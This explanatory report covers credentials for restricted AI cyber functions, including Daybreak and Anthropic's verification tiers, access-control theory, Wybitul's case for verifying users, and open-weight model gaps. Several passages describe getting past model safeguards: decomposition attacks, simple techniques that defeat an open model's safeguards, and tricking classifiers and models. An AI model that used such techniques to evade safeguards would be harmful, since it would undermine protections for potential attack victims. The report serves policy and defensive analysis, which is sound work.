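# Developer credentials for restricted AI functions: certification, revocation and audit

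## What a credential for an AI function is

A credential for an AI function is a verifiable grant that lets a named person, organization or program use something that an AI company withholds from ordinary accounts. The company may withhold an entire model or only part of what a model can do, such as writing working attack code for a security test. Either is called a privileged function, and the company withholds it because it could do serious harm. Most privileged functions are also dual-use, meaning they can serve legitimate or harmful ends depending on who uses them and why. For example, an exploit (code that takes advantage of a flaw in software) can help a bank's security team test its defenses or help a criminal gang break in.

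"Developer capability credential" is a general term for practices that AI companies have adopted since 2026, not the name of a single scheme. The best documented are OpenAI's Daybreak and Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, both for security work. In each, the company checks applicants and approves them for a tier, a level of access with its own permitted work, conditions and limits. The customer's staff then decide which colleagues can use it. The rules change from month to month, and those given here applied in October 2026. Anthropic last revised its page on 6 October.

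### How a request reaches a model

Most people use a language model through a website or phone app. Software developers more often use an application programming interface (API), which lets their own programs send requests to the model and receive its output. In both cases the model stays on computers that the AI company or a cloud provider runs, and the customer never holds a copy. Credentials depend on this arrangement because it means the company can look up who sent each request before returning an answer. A company that publishes a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, can't do this for copies that other people run themselves.

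Safeguards limit what an AI model returns to a user. *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma* (Wybitul, 2025) distinguishes safety training, which changes the model so that it declines requests that look harmful, from classifiers, which are separate programs that sort inputs and outputs and can block either. Both work mostly from the text of the conversation. They cannot check whether a user who types "I am a penetration tester" is telling the truth, but a credential gives them a fact from outside the conversation.

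A credential loosens an AI model's safeguards but does not switch them off. Anthropic adjusts only its cyber safeguards for approved customers. Its biology safeguards stay the same, and its usage policy still applies in full. OpenAI describes the benefit of Daybreak as "reduced refusals" and warns that some safeguards can still block an approved customer's work.

### Organizations, workspaces, roles and keys

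A company that buys API access opens an organization, the top-level account that holds its bill, staff list and settings. Within it, the company divides its work into compartments, which Anthropic calls workspaces and OpenAI calls projects. Each compartment has its own members, keys and spending limits. A bank might keep one for its customer chatbot and another for its fraud analysts. According to Anthropic's *Workspaces*, every request runs in exactly one workspace and can reach only the resources inside it. By default, an organization can have up to 100 workspaces at Anthropic and, according to OpenAI's *Managing projects in the API platform*, up to 2,000 projects at OpenAI.

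A role is a bundle of permissions. Anthropic's *Claude Console roles and permissions* lists six roles for the Console, the website where customers manage their API use. A Developer there can create keys and see what the organization spends, but only an Admin can also decide who belongs to the organization and in what role. OpenAI similarly distinguishes an organization's owners, who can create projects and see every key, from its readers, who can work only in projects they have been added to. Customers can also define their own roles. On OpenAI's platform, a person with several roles has the permissions of all of them, so an extra role can widen their access but never narrow it.

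Programs cannot log in as people do, so they send an API key, a long secret string, with each request. Some keys belong to a particular employee, and others belong to a service account, which represents a program rather than an individual. When a request arrives with an employee's key, OpenAI checks that both the key and the employee's role in the project grant the permission the request needs.

### Identity, permission and trust

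Authentication establishes who someone is. The US standards agency NIST defines it, in its *Glossary* for digital identity, as the process by which someone proves possession and control of an account's authenticator, such as a password or a cryptographic device. Authorization comes afterwards and determines what that person may do. *Authorization*, from the engineering association IEEE, explains that a user can prove their identity and still have an account that lacks permission for what they want to do.

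*Authorization* has several meanings. NIST's entry for the term lists more than a dozen definitions, including a permission that a user or program holds and a senior official's decision to accept the risk of running a system. Only the first of these matters here. Security testers also call a test "authorized" when the owner of the target system has agreed to it. An AI company cannot agree on the owner's behalf, and OpenAI states that Daybreak does not authorize activity on systems that the customer neither owns nor has explicit permission to test. A tester therefore needs the AI company's permission to use the function and the system owner's permission to attack the system.

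In certification, the issuer, the body that approves applicants, checks that an applicant is who it claims to be and meets the conditions for access. NIST calls the first part identity proofing, which means collecting and verifying evidence about who someone is. The second part concerns the applicant's work and practices. Anthropic asks applicants to describe what their team does and how it will use the model, and asks organizations to attest to certain security controls. A successful applicant becomes the holder of the credential.

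A password is a poor substitute for all this because it settles only the first question. An API key alone has the same limitation, and the service can't distinguish a thief who copies the key from the program that normally sends it. NIST defines "credential" more narrowly than this section does, as a record that binds an identity to an authenticator. Here, the word means the grant of access that rests on such a record.

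OpenAI says a commercial agreement or purchase does not by itself guarantee access to Daybreak, and a large customer has to go through review like any other. Professional licences count for more, but only as evidence. A company's in-house attack team that applies to Anthropic can show its skill through members with a recognized certificate in offensive security, published research, or a redacted report of a past test. In every case, it must separately document its security programme. Testers keep their certificates when they change employers, but Anthropic's approval covers only one organization account and does not extend to the same company's other accounts.

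### The access matrix and the older "capability"

Computer scientists developed much of the underlying theory more than fifty years ago, when many users began to share one machine. In *Protection*, Lampson (1971) represented permissions as a table called the access matrix. Each row is a domain (a user or program with its own set of powers), and each column is an object that needs protection, such as a file. The cell *A*(*d*, *x*) lists what domain *d* may do to object *x*. In Lampson's example, domain 1 owns file 1, can read and write it, and has given domains 2 and 3 permission to read it.

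There are also rules for changing the matrix, which affect how one person passes access to another. If a permission carries a copy flag, its holder can copy it into another domain's row, with or without the flag. The owner of an object can add any permission for that object to any row. A domain that controls another can remove permissions from the other's row. Lampson included the flag because without it nobody could stop an untested subordinate program from giving access away. He left open whether an owner should be able to revoke access that others already have to an object, though he noted that most systems of the time allowed it.

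This works only if the system knows whose row to read. In Lampson's example, program A, whose number is 6389, sends program B the message "31, 45, 9", and B receives "6389, 31, 45, 9". The system adds the first number from its own knowledge of the sender, and A cannot change it. A typed claim to be a penetration tester has no such protection, because the sender writes it.

Most cells of the matrix are empty, so no practical system stores the whole table. A designer can store the permissions by column, so that each object has a list of those who may use it, which Lampson named an access control list. The designer can instead store them by row, so that each program holds its own permissions. One entry in such a row, an object together with the rights to it, is a capability.

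Jack Dennis and Earl Van Horn of MIT introduced the word "capability" in 1966. The history *Early Capability Architectures* describes their design for a hypothetical operating system in which every running program pointed to a list of capabilities, each naming an object and stating the rights to it. A program could reach only the objects on its list. Any subordinate program it created started with an empty list. The parent could copy capabilities into that list, with the rights it specified, and later delete them, but it could not pass on a capability it lacked.

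In writing about AI, "capability" nearly always means what a model can do, as when a company reports that its newest model has stronger cyber capabilities. Wybitul uses the word this way even while building explicitly on Lampson's access control. To avoid confusion with the access-control sense, this report uses "privileged function" for what a company restricts and "credential" for the grant of access to it.

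Present-day AI credentials resemble an access control list more than a capability. When an issuer approves a bank, the approval attaches to the bank's account with that issuer and has no effect on other issuers' services. The API keys that developers routinely use are closer to the token of 1966, because anyone who has the string can use it unless the issuer adds further checks.

### From approval to withdrawal

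The life of a credential runs through five steps.

1. The issuer, today usually the AI developer itself, approves an organization. At both Anthropic and OpenAI an ordinary employee cannot submit the organization's application; an administrator has to do it.
2. The administrator assigns the access to particular people, roles, workspaces or projects. This is delegation, the passing on of some or all of one's approved access. On most of the products concerned, approval has no effect until the administrator has acted.
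3. A developer's request invokes the function. It has to come from an account or project that has the access, and OpenAI also requires Daybreak to be on for that request.
4. The service keeps a record. Anthropic makes data retention a condition of its programme, with exemptions for some organizations. Its API also labels each normal response with identifiers for the request, the organization and the workspace, according to Anthropic. None of the three names a person. An audit trail has to show who used a function, under whose authority and for what, so it needs more than these labels.
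5. The issuer or the administrator withdraws the access. Withdrawal before the credential would have expired is revocation, and Anthropic reserves the right to narrow or end access at any time if it sees activity that violates its policies.

Here, "administrator" always means the person inside the customer organization who controls its account, whom Anthropic and OpenAI variously call an admin or an owner. People sometimes use the word loosely for the body that runs a scheme, which would be Anthropic or OpenAI. The distinction matters because the issuer examines the organization, while the administrator largely chooses the individual users.

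### A fictional bank

A hypothetical bank employs 70 penetration testers, who attack its own systems with permission to find weaknesses before criminals do. Six other employees administer its account with the AI company and do no testing. A small group tests the systems that move money between banks. Anthropic lists interbank transfer infrastructure, along with power grids and flight operating systems, as examples of critical systems whose testing may call for its most closely reviewed tier, so the bank has reason to treat this group separately.

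Written as an access matrix, the bank's wishes look like this:

| | Ordinary use of the model | Offensive testing of the bank's systems | Testing of interbank transfer systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Penetration testers | use | use | none |
| Interbank group | use | use | use |
| Account administrators | use, assign | assign | assign |
| All other staff | use | none | none |

The bank cannot set up the third row as drawn on the Claude Console. According to Anthropic's documentation, an organization's admins automatically receive admin rights in all of its workspaces, so the six administrators can themselves use the functions that the bank wants them only to grant to others.

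## The argument for judging the user as well as the request

Under the fictional bank's plan, a penetration tester and a branch manager could send a model the same request and get different results. Wybitul argued in 2025 that AI companies should treat users this way whenever the wording of a request cannot settle whether an answer is safe. His argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Some requests are harmless or harmful depending on who makes them and why.
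2. AI companies learn who is asking, and why, mainly from what users type, and users can make that up.
3. Verified facts about a user, such as an identity document, an employer or a government certificate, are harder to fake.
4. Access to answers of this kind should therefore depend on verification.

His example for the first premise is the question "What features of viral surface proteins are recognized by human antibodies?" An immunologist designing a vaccine and someone trying to alter a virus to evade the immune system both need the answer, and could ask for it in exactly the same words.

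A company that judges only the text of a request must either refuse the immunologist, which is an over-refusal, or help the attacker, which is an under-refusal. Over-refusal is a practical complaint in computer security, where many defenders faced high refusal rates in 2026, according to Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model*.

Under-refusals can combine to do more harm than a single unwise answer. Most safeguards would stop a user who asked how to modify a virus to avoid immune detection. In a decomposition attack, the user breaks that request into a series of mundane questions and combines the answers. The question about surface proteins could be one of them. Making a model harder to trick does not help, because no single question involves a trick. Unlearning, which tries to remove knowledge from a model after training, does not help either, because it also takes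 the answer away from the immunologist, and many unlearning methods hide the knowledge without removing it.

### How the proposed system would work

Wybitul proposes that a model should refuse ambiguous requests by default and that users should be able to unlock them one subject at a time. The AI company would sort sensitive material into categories with the help of experts in each field, then choose how to verify users for each category. In his example from pathogen biology, basic knowledge stays open to everyone, protocols for the gene-editing method CRISPR require an identity check, and questions about viral surface proteins require a biosafety certification. Commercial identity checks cost less than $2 per user. For the riskiest categories, he would rely on certificates that governments already issue to people who handle dangerous pathogens.

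While the model writes an answer, the system has to work out which category the answer falls into. Wybitul considers three ways of doing this:

- The company could train separate models with different knowledge and send each user to the right one. An attacker cannot extract knowledge that a model lacks, but the company might have to maintain dozens of models.
- It could build one model with a separate module for each category. Engineers would first remove the sensitive knowledge from a model, then train a new model from it in which only the virology module learns from virology examples. When that module became active, an outside program would look up the user's authorization and stop the answer if there was none. An attacker who kept the module from activating would also lose the knowledge inside it.
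- It could adapt the classifiers that companies already run on inputs and outputs. This is the quickest route, but classifiers have to be fast and are often less capable than the model they watch, and attackers can exploit the difference.

The system's response would depend on how certain the classification was. If the answer clearly belonged to a restricted category, the system would refuse and tell the user which verification would unlock it. In a doubtful case, the system might let the model finish, log the exchange in more detail and review the answer before releasing it. Users who kept breaking the rules could face tighter limits.

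Wybitul calls the paper a high-level proposal. He built none of what it describes and ran no experiments, and the modular design remains theoretical. The schemes OpenAI and Anthropic now run are coarser, because one approval can cover a whole field of work.

### What verification would cost ordinary users

Verification places little burden on users if the company asks for it only where the model would otherwise have refused. A legitimate user can still accept the refusal, or can now get verified. Wybitul calls this a strict improvement, but that holds for safety only if the checks deter nearly all the people who would misuse the answers. Fixing under-refusals burdens users more, because the company has to put a check in front of material that anyone can get today.

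To estimate that cost, he imagined a badly calibrated system that demanded verification for every query related to pathogens. It would affect 0.85% of queries, based on the Anthropic Economic Index, a dataset of one million anonymized conversations from the free and Pro versions of Claude.ai, which Anthropic had grouped into narrow topics. Wybitul added up the shares of topics whose names contained strings such as "virus", "microb", "immune" or "infect", excluding those that also contained strings such as "nutri" or "agric". A similar search for biology of any kind gave 2.98%.

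This method can overcount or undercount. The list of strings includes "neuro" and "genom", so the total includes conversations that have nothing to do with pathogens. It misses a question about a virus if Anthropic filed the conversation under another topic. The dataset also leaves out API traffic, which probably includes much of biotechnology companies' use. The burden would also fall unevenly, since most people never ask about pathogens and a virologist may do so all day. The estimate is decent evidence that most users of a consumer chatbot would notice nothing, but it is little help in judging how much trouble a working virologist would have.

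Wybitul compares the 0.85% with the roughly 0.5% of queries that one existing set of classifiers wrongly refuses. He thinks the trade is already worth making in pathogen biology, where one study found that leading models had more tacit knowledge than 94% of expert virologists. He accepts that companies may prefer to leave things as they are in many other fields.

### Does a verified identity say enough?

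Verifying someone's identity can be useful without revealing their intent, but only if people who mean harm pass the check less often than others. Suppose, with invented figures, that one in 10,000 people who ask about a dangerous technique means harm, and that a check passes 80% of honest applicants and 5% of malicious ones. About one in 160,000 of those approved would then mean harm. The proportion falls sixteenfold because honest applicants are sixteen times as likely to pass. Wybitul's third premise, that verified facts are harder to fake, implies that verification helps, but he estimates neither pass rate, so we can't tell how much.

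People can also change after approval. An employee with a clean record may turn against the employer, or a criminal may threaten an employee's family. An outsider may steal an approved person's login. Wybitul does not discuss these cases, although his account of decomposition attacks suggests them. Once clever prompting stops working, an attacker needs a legitimate credential, and every approved account becomes worth stealing. The best reply is that verification makes people answerable as well as screening them. Wybitul expects cheap identity checks to serve mainly as a deterrent and as a record for investigators after an incident. That should discourage an employee with a career to lose, but it will do much less to stop someone who is acting under threat or doesn't expect to be caught. In those cases, the issuer has to rely on noticing the misuse and cutting off access quickly.

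One difficulty with the first premise is that harmful knowledge may be inseparable from harmless knowledge. Wybitul suggests dividing it into small pieces that experts could rate by how often each serves harmless or harmful ends. Growing a dangerous pathogen, for example, involves procurement, cultivation, purification and the use of specialized equipment. The Chemical Weapons Convention similarly lists a weapon's precursors along with the weapon itself. Wybitul concedes that some harmful projects may divide into pieces that legitimate work also needs.

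This problem is acute in computer security, because a defender who wants to repair a flaw and a criminal who wants to use it must both find it first. That overlap seems to strengthen the case for looking at the user, since the content of the request doesn't show which of them is asking. But the company must then either verify a great many people who do routine work, which is expensive, or leave the shared steps open to everyone. Wybitul proposes that companies try partial rollouts, measure the loss of usefulness and adjust the thresholds for each field.

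Some qualified people have no certificate that an issuer recognizes. A biologist may be unable to get a certificate for handling live pathogens, for instance, because they work only with computer models or because their country issues nothing equivalent. Wybitul proposes that companies work with regional authorities and approve such people manually in the meantime.

Something close to this exclusion has already happened in computer security. In the spring of 2026, Anthropic gave selected organizations early access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model that can find and exploit software flaws with little human help, under a scheme called Project Glasswing. Anthropic chose the participants, and the independent researchers who hunt for flaws for rewards got no access. Mosk (2026), in *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?*, tracked these researchers' later work. Those who had worked only on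 the participating firms' code reported 57% fewer flaws in it after the launch and about two and a half times as many in other companies' code. They were as likely as before to be active in a given month, so exclusion had moved them to other work without driving them out of the trade. Chinese and Russian firms had no such alternative, because Anthropic's terms bar them from all its models whatever their conduct, and manual approval cannot help a researcher whom the issuer excludes as a matter of policy.

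Finally, a system that ties sensitive questions to verified names creates a record that could leak or that a government could demand. A virologist's questions might reveal unpublished research, and a security tester's might list a client's weaknesses. Wybitul recommends clear privacy policies and tools such as Clio, an Anthropic system for studying how people use its models without exposing individual conversations. Such tools protect users when the company is studying general patterns. But an investigator trying to find out which employee asked for an exploit on a certain day needs the name, so a system that supports such investigations can't avoid some of the risk. A company can reduce that risk by limiting who may read the records and how long it keeps them.

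### The objection from open-weight models

The argument so far assumes that people the issuer turns away cannot get the same help elsewhere. Open-weight models cast doubt on that assumption, because users can run their own copies of the published weights without an identity check, and the developer cannot take those copies back.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, estimated in July 2026 that the best open model was 4 to 7 months behind closed models on cyber tasks. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* identified that model as GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai had released in June. On 70 short security tasks, it did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, closed models that were four months older. In long simulated attacks, including a 32-step attack on a corporate network that would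 take a human expert about 20 hours, it got as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. AISI had measured a gap of 6 to 10 months for open models released between January and September 2025.

AISI considers the long attacks weaker evidence because it used only a few. It also made no special effort to get the best performance from the open models, so the true gap may be a little smaller. Safeguards hardly hindered the testers. DeepSeek V4-Pro, the other open model in the test, sometimes refused a task, and the testers tried again. A long attack with DeepSeek cost an estimated $1.19, compared with roughly $85 for the two Claude models.

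Closed models made an unusually large jump in April 2026, with Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, and AISI warned that its estimate did not predict whether open models would match that jump. The first good test came in August, when Z.ai released GLM-5.3. NIST put it about four months behind the leading American systems, according to The Straits Times' *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say*. The research group Epoch AI uses a different index, and Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* places GLM-5.3 where closed models stood six to seven months earlier. The difference matters because four months before August is April, when Mythos Preview appeared, while six to seven months before August is January or February, before its release.

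Anthropic takes the first view. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) write in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that models comparable to Mythos Preview "have now arrived", and that simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64% to 100% of their simulated tests. Anthropic competes with Z.ai and has a commercial interest in showing that GLM-5.3's safeguards are weaker than its own, but its figures are specific. The Straits Times reported that GLM-5.3 produced working attacks on software flaws in 12% of attempts and Mythos in 14%.

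The gap looks wider when a model has to carry out a long operation. The security firm Irregular found that GLM-5.3 completed three of 13 multi-stage attacks at least once, whereas GPT-6 Astra completed nine of ten in a different test. The evaluation company Vals compared a restricted OpenAI model, GPT-6 Sol Daybreak, with an open model from DeepSeek. According to Mediafax's *Modelele AI chinezești aproape gratuite rivalizează cu cele americane de top*, the restricted model met about 81% of the objectives overall and the open one 73%. In the harder scenario, which required breaking into one company to reach another, they scored 27 and 21 out of 31. Another open model, Moonshot AI's Kimi K3, performed significantly below the newest closed models in UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026).

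A lag of four to seven months is therefore still a reasonable summary for cyber work, with the lower end fitting short tasks better and the upper end long ones. It does not carry over to biology, and AISI itself warns against drawing conclusions about other fields. Open models do weaken the biological case in one respect. NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) found that GLM-5.2's safeguards block fewer sensitive biology questions than those of American models, and that users who host an open model themselves can get round its safeguards anyway. Someone who fails a biosafety check can put the antibody question to such a model, although a count of refusals is not a measure of how good the answer would be.

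### What a few months are worth

Supporters of restriction can accept that it only delays attackers' access and still argue that the delay is useful. AISI describes the gap as preparation time, in which defenders with access to the best closed models can act before attackers have something similar. Policy researchers call such a deliberate head start "differential access".

Project Glasswing is the best test so far. Mosk compared 13 large US firms that had Mythos Preview with Chinese technology firms that could not get it. The firms with access more than doubled the number of flaws they disclosed, an increase of about 36 per firm per month. Vendors took no longer than before to fix reported flaws. Before the launch, attackers exploited 1.4% of the firms' flaws within a month of disclosure, and that share fell by 0.9 percentage points.

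That fall of about two thirds overstates the benefit, because the number of exploited flaws did not change. If disclosures double while exploitation stays level, the exploited share halves. This is good evidence that the extra disclosures did not lead to extra attacks, but much weaker evidence that they prevented any. Some of the flaws might have become serious attacks later, which the study could not observe. The choice of comparison also matters, because Anthropic picked the firms and Chinese companies work under different disclosure rules. A summary of the paper reproduced by Mediafax puts the gain at only about 40% against 26 large firms outside China.

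The head start was also short, and few organizations had it. The launch partners were already using Mythos Preview in March, before Anthropic announced Glasswing on 7 April, and roughly 150 more organizations gained access on 2 June. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported that Z.ai had announced GLM-5.3 in mid-August but held back the weights for two weeks to strengthen its safety controls. If GLM-5.3 matches Mythos Preview, the launch partners had a lead of roughly five to six months over people who relied on open models, and the organizations that joined in June had less than three. Everyone else benefits indirectly, when a company such as Microsoft or Apple repairs software they use and they install the repair. Mosk could not observe whether they installed it.

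Finding flaws early helps only to the extent that people can fix them. Glasswing's partners found more than 10,000 serious flaws within a month and had not yet disclosed most of them when Anthropic reported the total. In late October a wave of critical disclosures, which some called "Black October", strained emergency response teams. Lambert (2026), in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, treats the wave as the moment when AI's cyber risks began to materialize, though he sees the strain on responders as a sign that the system was working. A further month of delay is more useful to a company that can install fixes within days than to one that needs a year to replace an old system.

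Much of the useful preparation needs no restricted model. After AISI's latest tests, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre told organizations to fix flaws within hours rather than days, take unnecessary services off the internet and disconnect old systems they cannot patch. Peter Haigh, the agency's deputy technology chief, acknowledged that none of this was new, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*. The delay gives organizations time to follow the advice, whether or not they hold a credential.

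Those tests also show how much more capable one generation of models can be than the last. AISI built a simulated company network with strong defences and no planted route in. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra took control of it in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). The conditions favoured the models because AISI had switched off their safeguards, nobody was responding to the intrusion, and a faulty router gave them an easier start than AISI had intended. Even so, when capability rises this steeply, an open model a few months behind may be unable to do what the issuer is restricting.

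The open-weight objection is compatible with Wybitul's premises, but it limits how long his conclusion holds. Once a free model performs a function about as well as the restricted one, verification still takes honest users' time and reduces their privacy, but it no longer stops many attackers. An issuer that accepts his argument would have to review its list of restricted cyber functions every few months and lift the restrictions on those that open models can perform about as well.

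## Which functions are restricted and how they are switched on

OpenAI and Anthropic already revise what they restrict every few months, so far mainly by adding models and tiers. In February 2026, OpenAI launched Trusted Access for Cyber, a pilot that checked applicants' identities automatically, alongside the model GPT-5.3-Codex. On 14 April, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Expands Cybersecurity Program Before Deploying New Models*, it said it would extend the pilot to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams. It also released GPT-5.4-Cyber, a variant of GPT-5.4 trained to refuse less security work. Anthropic had announced Project Glasswing a week earlier.

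OpenAI has used the name Daybreak since May. Telecom Live's *OpenAI counters Anthropic’s Mythos with Daybreak and three GPT-5.5 cyber models* describes three levels of access at that time: ordinary GPT-5.5, GPT-5.5 with Trusted Access for defensive work, and GPT-5.5-Cyber for authorized attack tests. The Hacker News (2026) dates the release of GPT-5.5-Cyber to June. On 10 August, OpenAI introduced the current tiers, Daybreak Blue and Daybreak Red, together with GPT-5.6-Cyber.

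On 5 November, OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber* introduced the newest restricted model, which is designed to find and confirm exploitable flaws. The model is a version of GPT-6 Astra, and OpenAI rates its cyber capabilities "Critical", the highest level in its safety framework, according to International Business Times Australia's *OpenAI Releases GPT-6 Cyber to Vetted Security Teams*. At first, only selected Daybreak Red customers could use it. On the same day, OpenAI opened the older GPT-5.6-Cyber to all Daybreak Red customers, according to UA.News' *OpenAI releases GPT-6 Cyber with Critical rating*.

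Anthropic took longer to introduce tiers. Its Cyber Verification Program had a single level of access, which loosened the safeguards on its Opus and Sonnet models. The more capable Mythos models went to the organizations in Project Glasswing. On 21 August, Anthropic promised in *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) to add Mythos to the program. It did so on 6 October, when it replaced the single level with three tiers.

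### What each tier unlocks

The table gives Anthropic's tiers as of 6 October 2026 and OpenAI's as of 30 November. An exploit chain, which appears in the second row, is a series of flaws that an attacker uses one after another.

| Tier | Intended work | Who can hold it |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Daybreak Blue | Sorting reported flaws by urgency, reviewing code, analysing malware, responding to incidents, checking that repairs work | Individuals, companies and governments |
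| OpenAI Daybreak Red | Writing exploits, validating exploit chains, penetration testing, simulated attacks | Organizations, with a few individual exceptions |
| Anthropic Defense Access | Security operations, incident response, malware analysis, sorting and confirming reported flaws | Individuals and organizations |
| Anthropic Red Team Access | Penetration testing, copying known attackers' methods, writing exploits and other attack tools | Organizations, up to 75 users |
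| Anthropic Specialized Access | Attack tests on critical infrastructure, research into the most severe techniques | Organizations, up to 25 users |

Both companies draw the main line between defending a system and attacking it with permission. The line is hard to apply because exploiting a flaw is often the surest way to confirm that it is real. Anthropic puts confirming a flaw in its lowest tier, while OpenAI puts writing a proof-of-concept exploit in Red. A defender who only wants to check a reported flaw could therefore need a higher tier from OpenAI than from Anthropic.

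The two companies also differ in what changes when a customer moves up. Anthropic offers the same models in every tier, from Mythos 5.1, Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5 onward, and adjusts their cyber safeguards. OpenAI changes both the safeguards and the choice of models:

| Model | No Daybreak access | Blue | Red |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna, GPT-6 Sol | standard safeguards | reduced refusals | reduced refusals |
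| GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol, GPT-6.1 Terra | standard safeguards | standard safeguards, with one exception | reduced refusals |
| GPT-6.2 Astra, GPT-6.2 Sol | standard safeguards | standard safeguards | reduced refusals |
| GPT-5.6 Cyber | no access | no access | reduced refusals |
| GPT-6 Cyber | no access | no access | reduced refusals, after separate approval |

Blue has no effect on the newest general models, so a security team with Blue that replaces GPT-6 Sol with GPT-6.2 Sol gets the ordinary refusals. The exception in the second row is for a user with Blue whose organization also has approval for Red. OpenAI's *Enterprise Daybreak onboarding* omits this exception and says that Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol keep their standard safeguards with Blue, so a customer would have to test the combination of Blue and Red before relying on it.

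Anthropic prohibits some work at every tier: mass destruction of data or devices, denial-of-service attacks (which overload a service until it stops responding), physical damage, extortion, election interference, and any request with stated malicious intent. The list has no exception for consent, so on a plain reading, the fictional bank could not use Claude to flood its own website to test whether the site stayed up.

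OpenAI's limits depend mainly on whether the user has permission to act on a system. Its Cyber Abuse Policy prohibits using its services to compromise a system with malicious intent, without permission, or beyond the permission given. International Business Times Australia reported that OpenAI also limits GPT-6 Cyber requests that could severely harm critical infrastructure or essential services. By default, both companies let approved customers use the restricted functions only for internal work. A firm that wants to build them into something it sells needs a separate arrangement.

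### Fine-tuning, and results without the model

Fine-tuning, or training a finished model further on a customer's own examples, can also be a restricted function because it lets the customer change the model's behaviour, including its refusals. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, Google DeepMind, 2025) cites research in which even harmless-looking training examples weakened a model's safeguards. It suggests that customers could give their data to the company, whose staff would fine-tune the model and test the result.

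OpenAI took a simpler approach with GPT-5.6-Cyber and let nobody fine-tune it, according to *Daybreak Red*, its page for developers in August. The model did support web search, computer control, and a hosted shell, which lets it run commands on a machine that OpenAI provides. These tools increase the risk because they let the model carry out the steps of an attack as well as describe them.

A company can also withhold a model and provide only its results. Since 21 August, Claude Security, an Anthropic product for corporate customers, has used Mythos 5 to scan a customer's code for flaws. The customer receives a description of each flaw, ratings of its severity and the model's confidence, and a suggested repair, but cannot ask Mythos for an exploit. Anthropic argues that the greatest risk comes from direct access, because a malicious user can try to steer the model. That seems right, though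 a list of unrepaired flaws is also useful to an attacker. The arrangement is safest when the code belongs to the customer submitting it.

### One request through the API

Suppose a penetration tester at the fictional bank wants to know whether attackers could exploit a flaw in the bank's payment software. OpenAI has approved the bank for Daybreak Red. The tester's program sends a request to the Responses API, OpenAI's main interface for developers. The request sets two fields that concern access, `model` to `gpt-5.6-cyber` and `access_programs.cyber` to `daybreak_red`.

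For the request to get reduced refusals, OpenAI requires all of the following:

1. The bank's API organization has approval for Red.
2. An owner of that organization has turned Red on for the project. New settings can take about 15 minutes to work.
3. The program uses an API key from that project. A key from another project, even one belonging to the same bank, will not do.
4. The request names a model that the approval covers, along with the matching access setting.

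The `model` field selects the model, and `access_programs.cyber` selects the safeguards around it. If the tester entered `gpt-6-sol` and `daybreak_blue`, GPT-6 Sol would refuse less often. Changing `access_programs.cyber` to `standard` would restore the ordinary safeguards on the same model. According to OpenAI, choosing `daybreak_red` neither switches the request to a Cyber model nor grants access to one.

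In August, a single name could select both the model and its safeguards. According to OpenAI's troubleshooting guide at the time, a developer could enter `gpt-daybreak-red` as the model to reach GPT-5.6-Cyber. With separate fields, a program can use ordinary safeguards for most requests and select Red only when it needs an exploit. A developer who forgets the setting may get less access than their approval allows. GPT-6.1 Terra, for example, keeps its standard safeguards unless the developer specifies a different setting in the request.

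OpenAI's approval makes the bank eligible for Daybreak, but every Daybreak control starts switched off. The bank's customer chatbot may run in the same organization as its penetration tests, so if approval took effect everywhere at once, a stranger using the chatbot could reach a model with loosened safeguards. For the same reason, OpenAI doesn't let customers turn Daybreak on in the default project, where stray traffic is most likely to end up.

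People who use Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, through a ChatGPT account have a switch instead of the request field, and it is also off by default. Anthropic attaches access to a workspace or a role, so an administrator makes the choice earlier, when deciding who belongs to it. Anthropic's smaller plans skip that step. On a Team plan, Anthropic turns on Defense Access automatically for every user, which in a small firm would include non-technical staff such as an accountant.

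### Lifting the external classifiers

An issuer can give two users different answers through several technical methods. The simplest is to switch off the classifiers around a model it already runs. OpenAI did this with Daybreak Blue, which it described in August as removing the system-level safeguards that screened security requests to GPT-5.6 Sol, while the model itself stayed the same.

Approved users still encounter the refusals trained into the model. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) acknowledges that, even without the classifiers, GPT-5.6 Sol refuses some highly dual-use work, such as penetration testing of live systems.

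It also leaves the restricted ability inside a model that ordinary customers use. They can use that ability without a credential if they trick both the classifiers and the model. Shah and colleagues doubt that training alone can prevent this. They cite evidence that safety training mostly alters the first few words of a response, which suggests that the ability remains intact. They also point to image recognition, where researchers have written more than 9,000 papers over a decade on resisting deliberately misleading inputs without solving the problem.

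### Serving a more permissive model

OpenAI trains separate Cyber models because Blue leaves some refusals in place. GPT-5.6-Cyber is GPT-5.6 Sol with further training to make it refuse less and to improve it at specialized tasks such as finding unknown flaws. Only Red customers can select it.

OpenAI compared the two approaches using an internal test, the Advanced Cybersecurity Completion Rate, which measures how often a model carries out requests for advanced attack work, such as building an exploit chain or getting past a login. GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5% of the requests with its ordinary safeguards and 2.0% with Blue. GPT-5.5-Cyber completed 57.3%, and GPT-5.6-Cyber 95.0%.

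For this kind of request, nearly all of the difference came from retraining the model rather than from removing the classifiers. The test is a poor measure of Blue's value to defenders because it leaves out the malware analysis and code review that Blue is for. OpenAI did not publish the number of requests or explain how it graded the answers, and nobody outside the company has publicly reproduced the figures.

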